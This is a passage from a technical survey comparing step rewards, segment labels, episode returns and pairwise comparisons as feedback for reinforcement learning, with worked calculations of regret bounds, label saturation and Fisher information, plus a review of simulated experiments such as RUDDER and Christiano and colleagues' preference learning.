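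They also describe an environment with only two steps and known transitions. Its reward is a generalized linear function, meaning a known curve applied to a weighted sum of d features, and the agent has to learn the weights. The agent needs a number of outcome labels that grows exponentially with d, but about d²/ε² episodes are enough if every step is labeled.

A simple example shows how much information can be lost by adding just two rewards. Suppose each first action has an unknown score u, a weighted sum of d known features. The first reward is u. The second reward is −u if u is below 0.5, and −0.5 otherwise. With step labels, the agent sees u for every action it tries, so d well-chosen actions reveal all the weights. But the return is 0 for every action that scores below 0.5. There can be exponentially many actions in d, only one of which scores above 0.5, so an agent that sees only returns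 may have to try nearly all of them to find it.

The example also shows which assumption separates this result from the polynomial ones. Efroni and colleagues give every state-action pair its own reward, so their bound contains the factor A and is exponentially large when there are exponentially many actions. Ren and Xie assume data that cover the best policy. If C were 2 in the example, the one good action would appear in half of the trajectories, and its returns would stand out immediately. An exploring agent has no such data, and no dataset of reasonable size could cover all the candidate actions, so C_cov is exponentially large too. With step labels, the learner avoids the problem by learning weights from a few actions that predict the rewards of all the others, but it can't do this with outcome labels.

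Exploration also affects how an algorithm should fit its reward model. Many practical systems first fit rewards to the labels and then plan with the fitted rewards. Chen and colleagues show that an exploring agent can get stuck this way, even if it plans optimistically, because the fitted rewards can lead it to a region where new trajectories contain no information that would correct them. In the worst case, it stays stuck however many episodes it runs. Their algorithm instead chooses the reward and value models together. Among the pairs that fit the data, it favours those that predict a high return, so the agent can still seek out a reward that is plausible but untested.

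The algorithm is simpler when transitions are deterministic, because the reward for a step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state. The agent can therefore learn only a value model and compute the rewards from it. The values along a trajectory are related so that these differences add up to the return.

### Dividing an episode into segments

A rater might score an episode in several parts. Du and colleagues divide an episode into m segments of equal length and give the agent one label per segment, so m = 1 means one label for the whole trajectory and m = H means one for every step. If the labels are noisy sums of rewards, their regret bound depends on m only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues find the same for problems with d features, with upper and lower bounds that both grow as d√(HK).

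Du and colleagues' explanation is that the agent only needs to know how much a policy earns over the whole episode. Suppose an episode has 24 steps, each with noise of variance 1. A single label for the total has a variance of 24. If the episode is instead split into six equal segments, each segment's label has a variance of 4, but their sum still has a variance of 24.

This argument concerns the worst case, and in other problems the segments help a great deal. On Ren and Xie's chain, the agent has to judge each step separately. If it gets labels for ten segments instead of one total, each label contains the noise of ten steps instead of a hundred, and the number of trajectories in the earlier calculation drops from 40,000 to 4,000. This is consistent with the theorems. The lower bound of Du and colleagues, √(SAHK), is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √(SA), which is √(2H) on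 the chain because it has a different state at every step. The matching bounds of Liu and colleagues apply only to the hardest problem with d features.

Du and colleagues tested sum labels in a simulated environment with three states, five actions and 100 steps per episode. The reward was 0.5 in one state, −0.5 in another and 0 in the starting state. They varied m from 1 to 100 and averaged 20 runs of 1,000 episodes. Regret hardly changed for small m and fell slightly for large m, as the theory predicts. Finer labels have little to offer in this environment, though, because there are so few different rewards to tell apart.

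### Saturation of yes-or-no labels

The result is very different when the rater only approves or rejects each segment. In Du and colleagues' model, the probability of approving a segment with return x is p = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Each label depends on a single segment, so the overall level of the return doesn't cancel as it does when two segments are compared.

The slope of the curve at x is p(1 − p). If the return changes by a small amount δ, the probability of approval changes by p(1 − p)δ, while a single label has a variance of p(1 − p). Detecting the change therefore takes about

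1 / (p(1 − p)δ²)

labels. The slope also equals 1 / (e^x + e^−x + 2), so for a large return the number of labels grows roughly as e^x. Almost every label is then an approval, whether the segment was good or merely decent. This is saturation.

If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, the return of a segment can be as high as H × r_max / m. The regret bound contains the square root of the number of labels, which gives the factor

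exp(H × r_max / 2m).

Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponent, so no algorithm can avoid the factor in the worst case. Liu and colleagues extend the result to problems with d features. Their lower bound also contains √m, because yes-or-no labels are about as noisy on short segments as on long ones, but the difference to be detected is smaller on short segments. The numbers below are for H = 24 and r_max = 0.5.

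| Segments (m) | Highest return of a segment | Probability of approval | exp(H × r_max / 2m) | The same times √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.999994 | 403 | 403 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 | 20 | 28 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

With one label for the whole episode, the rater rejects the best possible trajectory about once in 163,000 attempts. Dividing the episode into six segments removes nearly all of the penalty. Dividing it further reduces the exponential factor a little, but √m grows, and the product is lowest at m = 12 segments, when the highest return of a segment is 1. More labels than that would add to the rater's work without lowering the bound.

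In their simulation for yes-or-no labels, Du and colleagues used nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes of 100 steps each. Four states gave a reward of 0.5 per step and four gave −0.5. The best action led to a positive-reward state 90% of the time, and each of the other four actions did so 10% of the time. Du and colleagues report that regret grew "explosively" as m decreased from 20 to 1. Over that range, the theoretical factor rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion.

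Actual regret cannot rise that much, because even the worst policy loses only about 79 points per episode compared with the best. The lower bound also doesn't apply to the simulation at m = 1, since it holds only after more than 10²¹ episodes. Saturation is still easy to see in this environment, where an agent that chose actions at random would average a return of about −24 and would probably not receive a single approval in 30,000 episodes. But part of the sharp rise in regret may come from the algorithm, which uses the worst-case formula to set its amount of random exploration. At m = 1 this amount is so large that 30,000 episodes of data would hardly reduce it. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but does not show how much of it comes from weak labels and how much from the algorithm's heavy exploration.

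Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, based on the states and actions in it. Their bound is best when the segments are equal in length. The number of labels grows so quickly with length that one long segment adds more labels than the shorter segments save. With H = 24 and r_max = 0.5, two 12-step segments have a highest possible return of 6 each, and their values of 1 / (p(1 − p)) add up to 811. Segments of 6 and 18 steps give about 8,127. But this calculation assumes that every segment could reach its highest possible return. If some stretches of a task always have returns near zero, longer segments would do no harm there, which the bound does not take into account.

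### How comparisons depend on trajectory length

A comparison applies the same curve to the difference between two returns, so it saturates only when the returns are far apart, no matter how high they are. In the hard case of Du and colleagues, the best action leads to a reward of r_max at every step, and any other action leads to a slightly lower reward at every step. With H = 24, r_max = 0.5 and a reward that is 5% lower, the two returns are 12 and 11.4. A rater who judges one trajectory at a time rejects the better one 6 times in a million and the worse one 11 times in a million, so the agent would need on the order of a million labels to notice a difference. A rater who compares the two prefers the better one with probability 0.65, so a few dozen comparisons would reveal the difference.

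The exponential lower bound for approvals therefore does not carry over to comparisons, but the mechanism behind it still applies when the returns in a pair are far apart. If two trajectories come from the same policy and their step rewards are independent, the typical gap between their returns grows with √H rather than H. For example, if each reward is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the gap has a standard deviation of about 3.5 for 24 steps and 7 for 100 steps. At a gap of 7, the rater prefers the better trajectory 99.9% of the time. Longer trajectories make more of the comparisons one-sided, but the share of close pairs falls only in proportion to 1/√H.

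Ren and Xie adapt OPAC to comparisons by replacing the squared error in the reward fit with the logistic loss and leaving the rest unchanged. The data consist of n pairs of trajectories from the same behaviour policy. Ignoring a smaller term, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(1 + 1/α) × H² × √(C/n).

Apart from the first factor, this is their bound for return labels, and they conclude that comparisons preserve the dependence on the horizon "up to preference-model constants". However, α depends on the horizon. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, a number γ multiplies the returns, so γ is the reciprocal of the judge's temperature. The definition of α uses the flattest part of the curve that any gap between −H and H could reach, which gives

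1/α = 2 × (e^(γH) + e^(−γH) + 2) / γ².

For a fixed γ, the first factor in the bound therefore grows roughly as e^(γH/2), the same kind of growth as for approvals. If the judge becomes less sensitive as trajectories get longer, so that γ = 1/H, this factor grows in proportion to H.

| Horizon H | √(1 + 1/α) with γ = 1 | √(1 + 1/α) with γ = 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 210 | 32 |
| 24 | 230,000 | 77 |

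The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of these values. Even the most favourable γ, about 2.4/H, leaves a factor of roughly 2.1 × H, because a judge erratic enough to avoid saturation also responds weakly to small differences. So at best, the guarantee for comparisons needs a number of pairs that grows as H⁶, compared with H⁴ for returns. The bound keeps its H² only if one treats α as fixed while H changes. A second constant in the theorem matters less, since it grows only about linearly with γH and affects the smaller term.

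These figures are upper bounds, and the number of labels actually needed may be much lower. The definition of α allows for returns that differ by H in every pair, but pairs from a common dataset cannot all differ that much. If the possible returns, from 0 to 24, are divided into 24 bands one point wide, two independent trajectories fall into the same band at least once in 24 pairs on average, however the returns are distributed. Comparisons within a band remain informative because the returns are at most one point apart. Ren and Xie give no matching lower bound for comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the exponential factor is unavoidable and how much comes from the method of proof.

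Some of it can be real when the returns form two distant groups. If half of the trajectories return about 2 and the other half about 22, comparisons within a group reveal small differences, but comparisons between the groups reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap, since a gap of 15 would produce practically the same verdicts as one of 20. As with a judge who never errs, this matters only if the agent has to choose between a risky route to the better group and a safe route whose return lies between the two groups. Numerical return labels would show the gap directly, with an error that depends on the noise and not on the size of the gap.

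Chen and colleagues extend their online algorithm to comparisons and report that it is statistically as efficient as with outcome rewards. Their scaling of returns makes this less surprising. If no trajectory returns more than 1, two returns never differ by more than 1, and a judge with a temperature of 1 prefers the better trajectory with a probability of at most about 0.73, so saturation cannot occur. Saturation reappears if the judge's sensitivity rises with the length of the task, as it does for a judge who responds to each step's reward in the same way however many steps there are.

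## Calculations of when a noisy return beats a comparison

The bounds for returns and comparisons leave out constants, so they don't show which label to collect when the noise in both is known. A calculation for a single pair of trajectories gives a more definite answer if the noise behaves as each method assumes.

### What each label assumes about noise

Least squares works with noise of any shape, as long as the noise averages zero for every trajectory. For example, a gauge could read 1 too low nine times out of ten and 9 too high the tenth time. Errors that cancel only between trajectories can still bias the rewards. If a rater in the three-step example (A = 1, B = 0, C = 2) always scores AB 0.6 too high and AC 0.6 too low, the errors average zero overall, but least squares gives rewards of 1, 0.6 and 1.4 no matter how many labels it gets.

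A rater's standards can also drift, since the rater may come to expect more as the agent improves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that absolute feedback generally depends on a policy that serves as an implicit baseline. Suppose the rater scores AB correctly early in training, later takes 0.5 off BC, and finally takes 1 off AC. The fitted rewards for A, B and C are then 0.75, 0.25 and 1.25, so C's reward exceeds A's by 0.5 instead of 1. If the rater instead scored all the recordings in random order at the end, drift would lower every trajectory's score by the same amount on average, and the variation around that average would be ordinary noise.

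A compressed scale causes a similar error. If a rater reluctant to give top marks scores AC as 2.5 instead of 3, A's lead over B falls from 1 to 0.5. A scale that shrank all gaps equally would only change the unit.

Comparisons cancel a shared offset, including any drift if the rater judges both trajectories at the same time. But the learner needs the right link, the function that turns a gap in return into a choice probability. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the link is known and depends only on the gap divided by a noise parameter. The Bradley–Terry model uses one such link. The older Thurstone model uses another, based on a judge who perceives the gap with a normally distributed error and picks whichever item looks better. The two links are hard to tell apart for small gaps but differ for large ones. If a Thurstone judge agrees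 with the Bradley–Terry formula at a gap of 1, a learner that assumes Bradley–Terry will estimate that judge's gap of 2 as 2.1 and a gap of 4 as 5.0.

The judge may also respond to something other than the sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers judges who respond to regret, which is how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. It includes tests in which the comparisons are generated from one of these models, regret or summed reward, and the learner assumes the other. When the learner assumes the wrong model, collecting more comparisons can make its reward estimates more precise but still wrong.

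Errors that affect only one side of a comparison don't cancel either. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the gap, β is the judge's attention and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the clip on the left. The choice probability determines only this sum. Swapping the clips at random would separate such a habit from the gap, but the choices would still determine only the product βΔ, as with an unknown temperature.

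### How much one pair reveals

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about an unknown number, here the difference Δ between the returns of two trajectories. The smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate of Δ from many independent labels is 1 divided by their total information.

Suppose each trajectory gets one score, with independent normal noise of variance σ². The difference between the scores has a variance of 2σ², so

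information from two scores = 1 / (2σ²).

Least squares achieves this precision for any noise distribution with the same variance, although other estimators can sometimes be more precise when the noise isn't normal.

For a Bradley–Terry comparison with a temperature of 1, the slope of the curve and the variance of the label are both p(1 − p), as they are for approvals. Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance, so

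information from one comparison = p(1 − p).

The pair of scores is more informative than one comparison if σ² is below 1 / (2p(1 − p)). This threshold applies if the effort goes into watching the two trajectories. If it goes into giving each answer, the two scores count as two labels and the threshold is half as high.

| Gap in return | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Information in one comparison | Returns win per pair viewed if σ² is below | Returns win per label if σ² is below |
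|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 28 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 549 | 275 |

When two trajectories have nearly equal returns, scoring both is more informative than comparing them once only if the scores' noise has a standard deviation below about 1.4. When the returns differ by 4, scoring is more informative even with a standard deviation of 5, because nearly every comparison comes out the same way.

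These figures depend on the judge's temperature T. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p)/T², with p calculated from Δ/T, so for a near tie, a return is more informative when its noise variance is below 2T². A judge with a temperature of 3 chooses so erratically that this threshold is 18. The better option therefore depends on the noise in the scores relative to the noise in the judge's choices. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, β is 1/T, so halving the judge's attention cuts the information in a near tie to a quarter.

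### The order of two returns is easier to learn than the gap

Fisher information measures how precisely the gap between two trajectories' returns can be estimated, but an agent choosing the better trajectory only needs to know which return is higher. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an imperfect reward estimate can still lead to a correct policy, and derives sharper bounds for data with clear preferences.

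At a gap of 4, a single comparison gives the right order 98% of the time but is poor evidence of how large the gap is. Two scores, each with a variance of 28, are equally informative about the size of the gap but give the right order only 70% of the time.

Repeated labels give a threshold for the order too. The chance that most of n comparisons favour the worse trajectory shrinks roughly as (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). The chance that the average of n scores for each trajectory gives the wrong order shrinks roughly as e^(−nΔ²/(4σ²)). The two rates are equal when

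σ² = Δ² / (−2 log(4p(1 − p))).

This is 2 for a near tie, as before, and rises only to 3.0 at a gap of 4 and 4.4 at a gap of 7. So fairly noisy returns are worse than comparisons for finding the better trajectory at all of these gaps. The advantage of returns at large gaps matters only when the agent needs the relative sizes of the gaps.

### How noise builds up over a trajectory

When rewards vary independently between 0 and 1, the variance of the return over H steps can be as high as H/4. At that maximum, it reaches the near-tie threshold of 2 after 8 steps and the threshold of 28 for a gap of 4 after about 113 steps.

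Gaps also widen as trajectories get longer. The next table combines this noise with the earlier case in which the average reward at each step is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. It uses a normal approximation for the gaps. The judge has a temperature of 1 and responds to the average rewards.

| Horizon H | Variance of a return label | Information from two scores | Comparison of a near tie | Comparison of a random pair, on average |
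|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.055 |

The information in two scores falls in proportion to 1/H. The information in a comparison of a random pair eventually falls more slowly, as 1/√H, as does the share of near ties. On average, a comparison becomes more informative than two scores at about 17 steps. Most of the information in comparisons comes from near ties, so they help the learner tell similar trajectories apart more than they help it measure large gaps.

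This advantage depends on how much of σ² comes from the measurement and how much from the run itself. If a faulty gauge adds noise to the score, a judge who watches the recording is unaffected. But if the rewards themselves vary, the judge may see the same lucky and unlucky steps that go into the return. For a near tie between 100-step runs, the comparison then provides only 0.012 units of information, less than the 0.020 from two exact totals. Returns provide more information at every gap in this case, because the difference between the totals is exact, while the judge gives only a yes-or-no answer about it, with added error.

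### Many items and many labels

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ask the same question for d items, each with an unknown quality. A score is the item's quality plus normal noise with variance σ_c². A comparison follows the Thurstone model, with noise of variance σ² in the perceived difference. All qualities lie between −B and B. They sum to zero, which fixes the overall level that comparisons can't determine. The learner divides n labels evenly, either among the items or among all possible pairs.

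Shah and colleagues study the minimax error, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. When n is large, the minimax error per item is

with scores: σ_c² × d/n,
with comparisons: between c₁ × σ² × d/n and c₂ × σ² × d/n,

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on B/σ. Ten times as many labels cut both errors to a tenth, and twice as many items double both. The choice between the labels therefore depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, however large the project is. Shah and colleagues extend the result in 2015 to a wider class of links. That version prints the same expressions as the total error over all items, which should be d times as large.

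The two errors scale alike because each item appears in n/d scores or 2n/d comparisons, and each label provides limited information. The errors stay within a constant factor of each other as the data grows, even though a score can take a hundred values and a comparison only two.

The proven constants are too far apart to settle most practical cases. In the 2014 theorem, c₁ = 0.0008κ and c₂ = 5/κ², where κ is the product of the probabilities of the two answers when the items are as far apart as possible. κ is largest, at 1/4, when the items are nearly equal. Even then, σ must be less than about a ninth of σ_c for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons win, and more than about 70 times σ_c for it to guarantee that scores win.

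Fisher information gives a much more precise answer for many nearly equal items. The error per item with comparisons is then about 0.79 × σ² × d/n, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if σ² is less than about 1.27 × σ_c². If judges compared items by privately scoring each one and subtracting, σ² would be 2σ_c² and scores would be more accurate. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only if judging two items side by side reduces the variance of the noise in their difference by more than 36% relative to subtracting separate scores. Shah and colleagues argue that people do not compare by scoring first, and in their experiments direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. They suggest collecting a few labels of each kind on items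 with known answers before choosing between them.

The per-label threshold given earlier also depends on the number of items. With d items, a fraction 1/d of the information in the scores concerns their common level, which comparisons don't measure. This fraction falls from half for two items towards zero for many, so for near ties and a Bradley–Terry judge, the threshold rises from σ² = 1 to almost 2.

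The guarantee for comparisons requires a known limit B. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite without one, because no fixed number of comparisons can measure a gap so large that the judge never errs. The constants worsen as B/σ grows, and B usually grows with H in long trajectories, which produces the exponential factors already described for long segments.

The total error also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues find that it stays proportional to d²/n when all pairs are compared equally often, or when every item is compared with one fixed reference. But if each item is compared only with the next in a chain, the error grows at least as d³/n, because the estimated difference between the two ends adds up the errors of all the links. For 20 nearly equal items and the same number of labels, a Fisher calculation gives the chain 7 times the total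 error of the all-pairs design and the fixed reference about 1.9 times. A robot project could easily have the chain's problem if raters compare each attempt with the one before it. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower bounds and confirmed one direction of a conjecture by Shah and colleagues about how the error depends on the choice of pairs.

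### Ratings that distort the scale

Shah and colleagues assume that scores are right on average. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the average rating be an increasing function of the true reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a state, takes one action and receives one reward, so there is no sequence of steps. The learner has a fixed set of ratings and tries to find the action with the highest true reward. That action still has the highest average rating, but the gaps between actions' average ratings can differ from the gaps between their true rewards.

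In Ji and colleagues' main example, an action with a true reward r between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of r². Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, while 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81. They present this as a model of raters with strong opinions. The noise in a rating also grows with r² and has heavier tails than normally distributed noise, so extreme errors are more common.

Ji and colleagues analyse a cautious algorithm that subtracts a penalty from each action's average rating and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is larger for actions with fewer ratings. They prove that if the penalty is based only on the variance of the noise, the average loss can stay at a fixed fraction of the reward range however many ratings there are. The proof uses n² actions for n ratings. About half the ratings go to the best action, and the rest are spread so thinly that, with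 reasonable probability, no other action gets more than one. One of these single ratings is then likely to contain an error too large for the penalty to offset. They also show that a penalty designed for the exact shape of the noise avoids the problem. It would also disappear as ratings accumulated if the number of actions were fixed, so the concern is having far more actions than ratings.

Their second result concerns how fast the loss shrinks when the ratings cover every action. An average of n ratings has an error proportional to 1/√n. If the expected rating is r², where r is the true reward, an error of that size can hide a difference in r proportional to its square root, n^(−1/4). Ji and colleagues therefore state that the loss can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), whereas unbiased Bradley–Terry comparisons guarantee n^(−1/2). At the slower rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many labels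 instead of 4.

The slowdown occurs in some cases, but the paper's example doesn't demonstrate it. The proof sets the worse of two actions at r = 0.5, where the curve r² is not flat. With 10,000 ratings and σ = 1 in the paper's noise model, the rewards would be 0.5 and 0.6 and the average ratings 0.25 and 0.36. The difference of 0.11 is about ten times its standard error, so the learner would almost never choose the worse action. The general theorem behind the example also assumes that the difference between two average ratings is at most a constant times the rating of the difference in reward. The curve r² violates this assumption for two nearly equal rewards above zero.

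The rate slows to n^(−1/4) only where the rating curve is flat and the noise doesn't vanish. For example, suppose two actions have rewards of 0 and 0.1 but average ratings of 0 and 0.01, and every rating has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 5,000 ratings of each action, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, as large as the difference. Unbiased ratings would differ by 0.1, or ten standard errors. In Ji and colleagues' example, the noise is proportional to r², so it vanishes where the curve is flat.

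The guarantee for comparisons also has a weakness, a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs and rewards up to 1, it contains a factor of about 22,000. This is probably much too pessimistic, since the candidate rewards never differ by more than 2, so a factor of about 9.5 should be enough. But the two rates alone don't show which label is better for a dataset of ordinary size.

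### What happens when both labels have the same bias

An analysis that assumes biased ratings and unbiased comparisons favours comparisons from the start. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the distorted rewards. In this model, a distortion that shrinks the gap between two actions' rewards makes both ratings and comparisons less informative.

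One paper compares how many ratings and how many comparisons are needed to find the better of two actions with a failure probability of at most δ, when the distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1. It concludes that the ratio of ratings to comparisons is always below 0.25σ², where σ² is the variance of the rating noise. Ratings would then need fewer labels whenever σ² is at most 4. The Fisher calculation gives a per-label threshold of σ² = 1 for a near tie, so the two results disagree by a factor of four.

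The difference comes from their proof. Write Δ for the distorted gap and L for log(1/δ). For small gaps, the counts are as follows.

| | Count in the proof | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | σ²L/Δ² | 8σ²L/Δ² |
| Comparisons | 16L/Δ² | 8L/Δ² |
| Ratio | σ²/16 | σ² |

With m ratings for each of the two actions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of ranking them in the wrong order to e^(−mΔ²/(4σ²)). The learner therefore needs m = 4σ²L/Δ² ratings per action, or 8σ²L/Δ² in total. The proof puts a factor of 2 on the wrong side of the inequality, which makes m four times too small, and then counts the ratings for only one action. For comparisons, the proof uses a Chernoff bound that is loose for near ties, so it gives twice the necessary number of comparisons.

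For small gaps, the formula in the proof tends to σ²/16, although Ji and colleagues give the limit as 0.25σ². The corrected ratio is close to σ² for all gaps up to 1, which agrees with the Fisher threshold. When the variance of the rating noise is between 1 and 4, comparisons need fewer labels than ratings, contrary to the published claim.

Their broader conclusion, that comparisons have no automatic advantage if both labels share the same bias, still holds after the correction. But "equal" noise is hard to define. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the judge prefers the best possible action to the worst only 73% of the time. Such a judge is very erratic, and ratings with a standard deviation of 0.2 would need only a twenty-fifth as many labels as its comparisons. If the temperature were also 0.2, the judge would prefer the best action 99% of the time, and for near ties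 the two kinds of label would be equally efficient.

Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's comparisons are probably less biased and less noisy than their ratings. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the paper's calculations show only that such a difference would be enough to explain the success.

### From single items to trajectories

Both Shah and colleagues and Ji and colleagues treat single items, which can collect many labels each. A trajectory of any length hardly ever recurs, so the learner has to combine labels from different trajectories through the steps they share. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the Fisher information for comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With visit counts as the features, the information about the reward of one state-action pair, if all other rewards are known, is

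(difference in visits)² × p(1 − p).

Two scores give the same expression with 1/(2σ²) in place of p(1 − p), so the threshold for a pair of items also applies to a pair of trajectories.

The formula also shows which trajectories to compare. Suppose two trajectories differ only in that one contains k extra visits to a state-action pair worth 1. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the information from a comparison is 0.20, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.28, and for k = 10 it is 0.005. Extra visits increase the reward's effect on the difference in return, but they also widen that difference until the judge's choice is almost certain. With scores of fixed variance, the information keeps growing as k².

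Bias is a more serious problem for trajectories than for single items. An increasing distortion never changes which item is best, but ranking trajectories correctly isn't enough when transitions are random, as with judges who never err. In the three-step example, suppose a rater reports the square of each return, so AB, AC and BC get 1, 9 and 4. Least squares fits these ratings exactly, with rewards of 3, −2 and 6 for A, B and C. Suppose also that an agent starting with A reaches C 40% of the time and B otherwise, while an agent starting with B always reaches C. The true expected return is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from A and 2 from B, so B is the better start. Under the fitted rewards, A gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2 and B gets 4, so the agent chooses A even though the rater ranked all three trajectories correctly. A Bradley–Terry judge who responded to the squared returns would mislead the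 agent in the same way.

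## Experiments in simulated tasks

Exact returns should never be less useful than exact comparisons, because two returns show which trajectory's is higher. Experiments are needed to test whether a learner can use the extra information, and most of them use a simulator with a built-in reward. The experimenters hide this reward from the agent, train the agent only on labels computed from it, and then use it to evaluate the agent's behaviour.

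Ren and colleagues created return labels by setting the reward to zero at every step except the last, when the agent receives the total reward for the episode. Christiano and colleagues generated comparisons with an oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher total reward and reports a tie when the totals are equal. Ties are fairly common in Atari games, where neither clip may contain any points. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score on the screen, since the network could otherwise have read the reward from it.

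Scores from the experiments of Ren and colleagues and those of Christiano and colleagues are not directly comparable, because the labels differ and robot tasks with the same name can differ too. Ren and colleagues label every episode, but one label can cover 1,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues give the agent only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, each for two clips of at most 60 steps. Ren and colleagues also let most of their robots' episodes end early, while Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty.

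### Return decomposition with delayed rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks they built, all of which are hard for older methods. In one, a bomb goes off at the end of the episode. The agent can run away at once and collect small rewards, or it can first visit the bomb and try to defuse it, which works only half the time but gives a reward of 1,000 at the end. In another, the agent makes a single choice and then moves through a tree at random, and every node it visits adds to the final reward. In the last, only the first two of 20 moves matter, and the better opening gives an immediate reward of -50 but a reward of 150 at the end.

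Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran 100 trials for each delay length and counted the episodes needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every competing method in all three tasks. Its advantage over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay.

Two of these tasks have random returns, but for different reasons. In the tree, the visited nodes fully determine the return. Monte Carlo learning has to average over the random paths, while RUDDER's network takes the agent's path as input. The bomb task has real label noise, because two identical visits to the bomb can have returns that differ by 1,000 (a standard deviation of 500). RUDDER learned the task despite this noise, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues varied only the delay, so the results don't show how much noise it can tolerate. They also left out the buffer of surprising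 episodes, the part of RUDDER most likely to amplify errors in the labels.

They then added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. They had tuned the settings for PPO alone, which should favour PPO if anything. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29. This is weak evidence of a general benefit. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

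The gains were much larger in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues singled out for their delayed rewards.

| Game | Frames from the first relevant action to the reward | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, RUDDER redistributed the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. It therefore seems to help where a long delay before the reward is the main difficulty. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it may not be effective in tasks without delayed rewards, because training the extra network takes time.

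Ren and colleagues later tested their randomized return decomposition (RRD) on walking, running and swimming robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, giving only the total reward at the end of each episode. They ran each task 30 times and used the same settings for every task. They compared RRD with several methods, including RUDDER and IRCR, the uniform-credit method of Gangwani and colleagues, which had the best published results at the time. RRD generally learned faster than the other methods and ended with better policies. Its final policies were usually better than those of IRCR, so estimating which steps earned more reward helps even in tasks where a robot earns some reward at nearly every step.

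They also varied K, the number of steps that RRD samples from an episode to predict its return. Each training batch contained 256 steps, so it could include up to 256 return labels with K = 1, but only two with K = 128. Larger values of K still generally did better, though raising K above 64 made a clear difference only for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes never end early. So the accuracy lost by smoothing the rewards seems to matter more than the number of labels in a batch. However, all these returns were exact, and with noisy returns a batch of two labels would give a much less reliable update.

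### Exact totals and exact comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first tested comparisons alone. In eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons from the oracle nearly matched one trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 comparisons it did slightly better. They suggest the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave reward for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. An agent's score is therefore an imperfect measure of how accurately a method has recovered the rewards.

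The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 comparisons, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q*bert it eventually came near that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached that level.

In the next experiments, the oracle reported the exact total reward of a clip instead of a comparison between clips, and the network fitted these totals by squared error instead of logistic loss. The robot experiments used 700 labels and five runs, and the Atari experiments generally used 5,500 labels and three runs.

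In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact reward totals for clips. The totals must have contained enough information, because 700 different exact totals determine the order of 244,650 pairs of clips. The problem must be in how the network learned from them. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that the scale of the rewards varies substantially. Under squared error, clips with large returns then dominate the fit.

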